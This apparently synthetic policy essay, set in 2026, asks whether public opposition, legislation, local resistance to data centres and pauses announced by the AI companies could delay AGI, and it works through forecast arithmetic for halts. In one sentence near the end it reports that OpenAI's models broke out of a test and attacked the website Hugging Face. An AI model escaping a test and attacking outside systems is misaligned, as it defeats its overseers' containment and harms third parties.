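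High use and spending don't resolve the complaint that the public wasn't consulted. People who buy a product aren't choosing what the company should build next, and employees who have to use AI have even less say than those who can refuse. Markets also give the most weight to whoever spends the most. Five customers account for a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, while the roughly 1.1 billion people who use ChatGPT for free, and the billions who don't use it, have almost no influence through spending.

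## Working out whether weak public support delays AGI

Most Americans want AI to slow down, but this affects when AGI arrives only if it leads somebody to stop or slow the work. In 2026, local opponents held up data centres worth billions of dollars, and public fears helped bring the heads of the AI companies to the White House. Neither has yet slowed a leading company's progress on its models, and many published forecasts don't account for the possibility that public opposition could do so.

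### Forecasts that leave politics out

Since August 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead have forecast when each milestone would arrive if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, it was unclear whether their forecasts allowed for delays such as new laws. Their documentation implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had been assuming there would be no such delays. They now think a conditional forecast is more informative than a guess about how far governments will interfere. This is reasonable, since a legislator considering a ban needs to know what would happen without one. But it means that Kokotajlo's median of November 2027 for the Automated Coder assumes no interference, so anyone who expects some should give a later date for when it will actually exist.

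AI Impacts likewise asks researchers to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science. The AGI questions on Metaculus and in the LEAP survey don't make this assumption, so those dates should already reflect whatever chance the forecasters give to a ban. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also asked LEAP panellists which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its summary doesn't list their answers.

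In the panel's next wave, in May and June, experts forecast one possible obstacle, government restrictions on releasing AI systems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. Panellists who expected an early restriction noted that Anthropic had already voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, and said this suggested that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to act. Those who expected a late one argued that voluntary restraint makes government action less necessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it.

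A ban on releasing a model would directly delay AGI as LEAP defines it, because the definition requires the system to be for sale. The ban would have much less effect on when AGI first exists, because the company could keep training the model and using it for its own research.

The LEAP experts' date was 2050, while Kokotajlo and Lifland's medians for TED-AI that same spring were about mid-2029 and mid-2033. Politics explains little of this gap of at least 16 years. Even if everyone were certain of a three-year halt, it would move a median by only three years, so the two groups must disagree mainly about the technology.

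### What a halt does to the median

A forecaster who has estimated when AGI would arrive if development were uninterrupted can adjust that estimate for the chance of a political halt. If h is the chance of a halt, F is the chance of AGI by a given year without a halt, and G is the chance with one, then the overall chance of AGI by that year is (1 − h) × F + h × G.

The invented forecast used earlier to show how dates should move puts the median at the end of 2032. If a halt began at the end of 2028 and lasted three years, G would stay at 15% until the end of 2031, then repeat the original forecast three years late. With a 30% chance of a halt, the chance of AGI by the end of 2033 is 0.7 × 56% + 0.3 × 35%, or 49.7%, so the median moves about a year later. With a 60% chance of a halt, the median is a year later still.

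| Chance of a halt from the end of 2028 | Median if it lasts three years | Median if it is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| None | End of 2032 | End of 2032 |
| 30% | About the end of 2033 | End of 2035 |
| 60% | About the end of 2034 | None |

A temporary halt delays the median AGI date by roughly the length of the halt times its probability. This shortcut doesn't work for a permanent halt. With a 60% chance of one, the chance of AGI never rises above 49%, so there is no median date.

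The calculation assumes that a halt is equally likely however close AGI is, but governments would probably be more willing to act if AGI looked near. Suppose the chance of a three-year halt is 60% if AGI would otherwise arrive between 2029 and 2031, and 15% if it would arrive later, which still averages about 30%. The median arrival date hardly changes, but the chance of AGI by the end of 2031 falls to 26%, compared with 35% when the chance of a halt doesn't depend on when AGI would arrive, and 43% with no halt at all. Political resistance can therefore matter much more to someone planning for the next five years than its effect on the median suggests.

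A halt could also delay AGI by less time than it lasts. If researchers kept developing better algorithms and companies kept buying chips during it, progress would be unusually fast afterwards.

### Laws and the White House accord

The strictest proposal so far is Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI. Sanders announced it on September 3, 2026, and presented the full bill with Representative Greg Casar on September 23. The pause would last until a new federal agency had written safety rules. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that companies could be forced to dissolve and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

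The bill's reach depends on how it defines superintelligence. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the banned systems as those that exceed human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. But the summary MeriTalk cites also includes AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. On that wording, the bill would permanently ban AGI too, although many Americans who oppose superintelligence would accept AGI shown to be safe.

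About two thirds of likely voters supported the bill in one poll, but the Los Angeles Times reports that it is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules. This is partly because hardly any voters rank AI among their main concerns, so politicians lose little by ignoring their opinion on it. AI is likely to matter more in the 2028 presidential campaign, and possible candidates were already publishing plans in September. But a president elected that November would not take office until January 2029, which would be too late for a new law to delay AGI if it had already arrived.

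On September 29, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia met and signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

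Nothing in those terms requires slower development. Audits may take some time, but a company could pass every one and still train its next model on schedule. The accord does say that it may make sense to turn these steps into law later. It could therefore become the start of real regulation, or it could give Congress a reason to do nothing, and the second seems more likely while the president praises the companies for policing themselves. (On the same day, he ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so future official statements about superintelligence may refer to any AI at all.)

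The federal government had acted much more forcefully in June. It issued an export-control directive on June 12 that suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* reports that the government blocked powerful models from both Anthropic and OpenAI earlier in the year, and that the companies complied until it reversed the orders. The government's stated reason was national security. This is good evidence that Washington can restrain the companies quickly, but hardly any evidence that voters can make it do so.

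### Refusing data centres

Local opponents have had more success than legislators. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of the year. The total fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). For the whole of 2025, TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026) gives a figure of $156 billion. Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums in the first quarter of 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of passing the first.

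These totals overstate the damage to AI development. They combine cancelled projects with ones that may be delayed by only a few months, and a developer that one county turns away can build in another. Developers are also challenging restrictions. Hill County in Texas rescinded a one-year ban on new data centres in rural areas after a developer sued.

The largest obstacle is in Texas, the fastest-growing data-centre market in the country. On August 3 Governor Greg Abbott told regulators to connect no new data centres to the grid until they had audited the projects' use of power and water. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that large customers were asking for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and that about 90% of the requests came from data centres. In September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop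 issuing permits for data centres, according to Fox 26 Houston's *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers* (2026).

More than 1,800 data center projects were waiting to connect to the grid, but the order pausing connections has large gaps. *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that the order exempts projects that generate their own power and those outside the main Texas grid. The state's agriculture commissioner called it "all hat and no cattle". *Data center audit lacks specifics* (Cobler, 2026) reports that policy watchers also doubt that the audit would curb growth. Developers could never have built most of the 474 gigawatts in the queue, so its size is a poor measure of how much construction the pause delays.

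Residents who oppose data centers mostly object to noise, water use and electricity bills, not to AGI. Even if they have never thought about AGI, they could delay it by keeping chips from getting the electricity they need to train models.

But the delay is shorter than the share of projects lost might suggest. Suppose the computing power available for AI doubles every year (an invented rate), and opposition permanently removes a quarter of it. The industry would then reach any given level log₂(4/3) years late, or about five months. Even losing half would delay it by only a year. Opposition would cause a much longer delay if it slowed the growth itself. If computing power took 18 months to double instead of 12, four doublings would take six years instead of four. So far there is little sign of such a slowdown at the leading companies. In October METR saw no evidence that a lack of computing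 power would seriously hold Anthropic back within a year.

### Investors and the companies' own restraint

Public hostility could also delay AGI by frightening investors. OpenAI is the more exposed of the two leading companies, because its revenue covers less than half of its costs. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that in late September OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. $30 billion would cover a little over eight months of operating losses at the third-quarter rate. If investors came to expect a ban, OpenAI would have to cut its spending quickly.

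They don't seem to expect one. Anthropic's prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" but still described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. OpenAI did postpone its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that Altman sees some conflict between caution and what public shareholders want. Meanwhile, he was raising private money, so the postponement won't necessarily slow the company's research.

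The companies' leaders have gone furthest in their public statements. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed a petition on July 28 asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for slower improvement in AI capabilities. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

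Amodei wants much less than a halt. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* quotes him as writing that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports his view that an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time well. In the example above, if companies carried out his proposal, a one-year delay would shift the median about as much as a 30% chance of a three-year halt, and a two-year delay about as much as a 60% chance.

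It is much less clear that they will. The only step of Amodei's three-part plan that Anthropic committed to unilaterally was giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Such access lets outsiders see how fast a company is moving but doesn't slow it down. A real slowdown would need rivals to agree, and The Business Times notes that antitrust enforcers might not let them. Four days after the essay, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported a split over whether to coordinate. On the day of the White House accord, OpenAI announced a range of products meant to make AI more capable and independent.

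Public opinion didn't prompt these calls either. Amodei's reasons were AI's growing ability to improve itself and an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked the website Hugging Face. Company leaders and the public share some worries, so those worries could lead to a slowdown even if the polls had no influence on it. A forecaster should count the delay in either case, but a critic can't use a delay that the polls didn't influence as evidence that the public's wishes matter.

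### Pressure to keep going

Businesses provide more than two thirds of the two leading companies' revenue, and they mostly switch to better models when they appear. A company that slowed down alone would risk losing those customers to a rival. Opponents cannot put equivalent pressure on it, because most of them pay AI companies little or nothing.

The wider economy has also come to depend on spending on AI. According to Rugaber and colleagues, investment in data centres has sped up growth and lifted the stock market, which has led richer Americans to spend more. A government that stopped AI development to avoid harms that might come later would risk a fall in share prices before the next election.

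China is the hardest obstacle to a long delay. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) quotes Amodei's warning that not building AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". If only American companies stopped, AGI would be delayed by little more than the time their Chinese rivals needed to catch up. The AI Futures authors estimate that those rivals are about six months behind. The delay could be longer, since Chinese developers would no longer have newer American models to learn from. But a three-year halt in the United States would not delay AGI by three years unless China agreed to it or couldn't continue. The Sanders bill addresses this by directing the government to seek international agreements and use export controls.

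### Whether AGI is inevitable

People who think companies will build AGI regardless of what the public wants can point to September 2026. That month, the heads of the leading laboratories called for a slower pace, a senator proposed a popular ban, and far more Americans told pollsters they wanted a slowdown than opposed one. Yet the month ended with a voluntary agreement that didn't slow anyone down. Conditions for a slowdown will rarely be so good, short of a disaster.

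The opposing view is that the date of AGI is a political choice, and that talk of inevitability hides this. The best evidence is how easily governments have intervened when they wanted to. Washington cut off foreign access to two leading models with one directive, and Abbott stopped new grid connections in Texas with a letter. AGI development depends on a handful of companies, whose leaders fitted around one table at the White House, and on buildings too large to hide. Governments have controlled nuclear weapons, which also need large and expensive facilities, far better than they have controlled software. Opinions within the industry can change too. In 2023 Amodei thought slowing AI down made little sense, but three years later he was leading the campaign for a slowdown.

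Forecasts can help to hide the choice of whether to slow AI development. "AGI by 2028 if nobody slows it down" easily becomes "AGI by 2028" in a headline, and a legislator who reads the short version may conclude that a law would be pointless. If enough legislators do, the forecast makes it more likely that nobody slows AGI down, as it assumed. Early dates can also prompt calls to slow down. The July petition asked for a way to do so because the companies thought they might be close to automating AI research.

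Over the next two or three years, people who expect AGI regardless of public wishes are more likely to be right. But the evidence doesn't show that AGI is inevitable, because governments have barely tried to stop it and we don't know that they would fail. Public support for a slowdown is already high, so whether governments try probably depends more on whether something makes the issue urgent than on how many people want a slowdown.

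LEAP's experts give a median chance of 62% that, by 2050, AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If such an event happens at all, they give a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying these gives about 15% by 2031, though combining two medians is rough. Not every such event would lead to a three-year halt, and governments might impose one without waiting for a disaster. The experts also gave only a 50% chance by 2030 of a much milder step, restricting a release, although they answered before the events of the summer and autumn. A 60% chance of a three-year halt starting in 2028 therefore looks far too high, and even 30% looks high. With a chance below 30%, the median in the example moves by less than a year.
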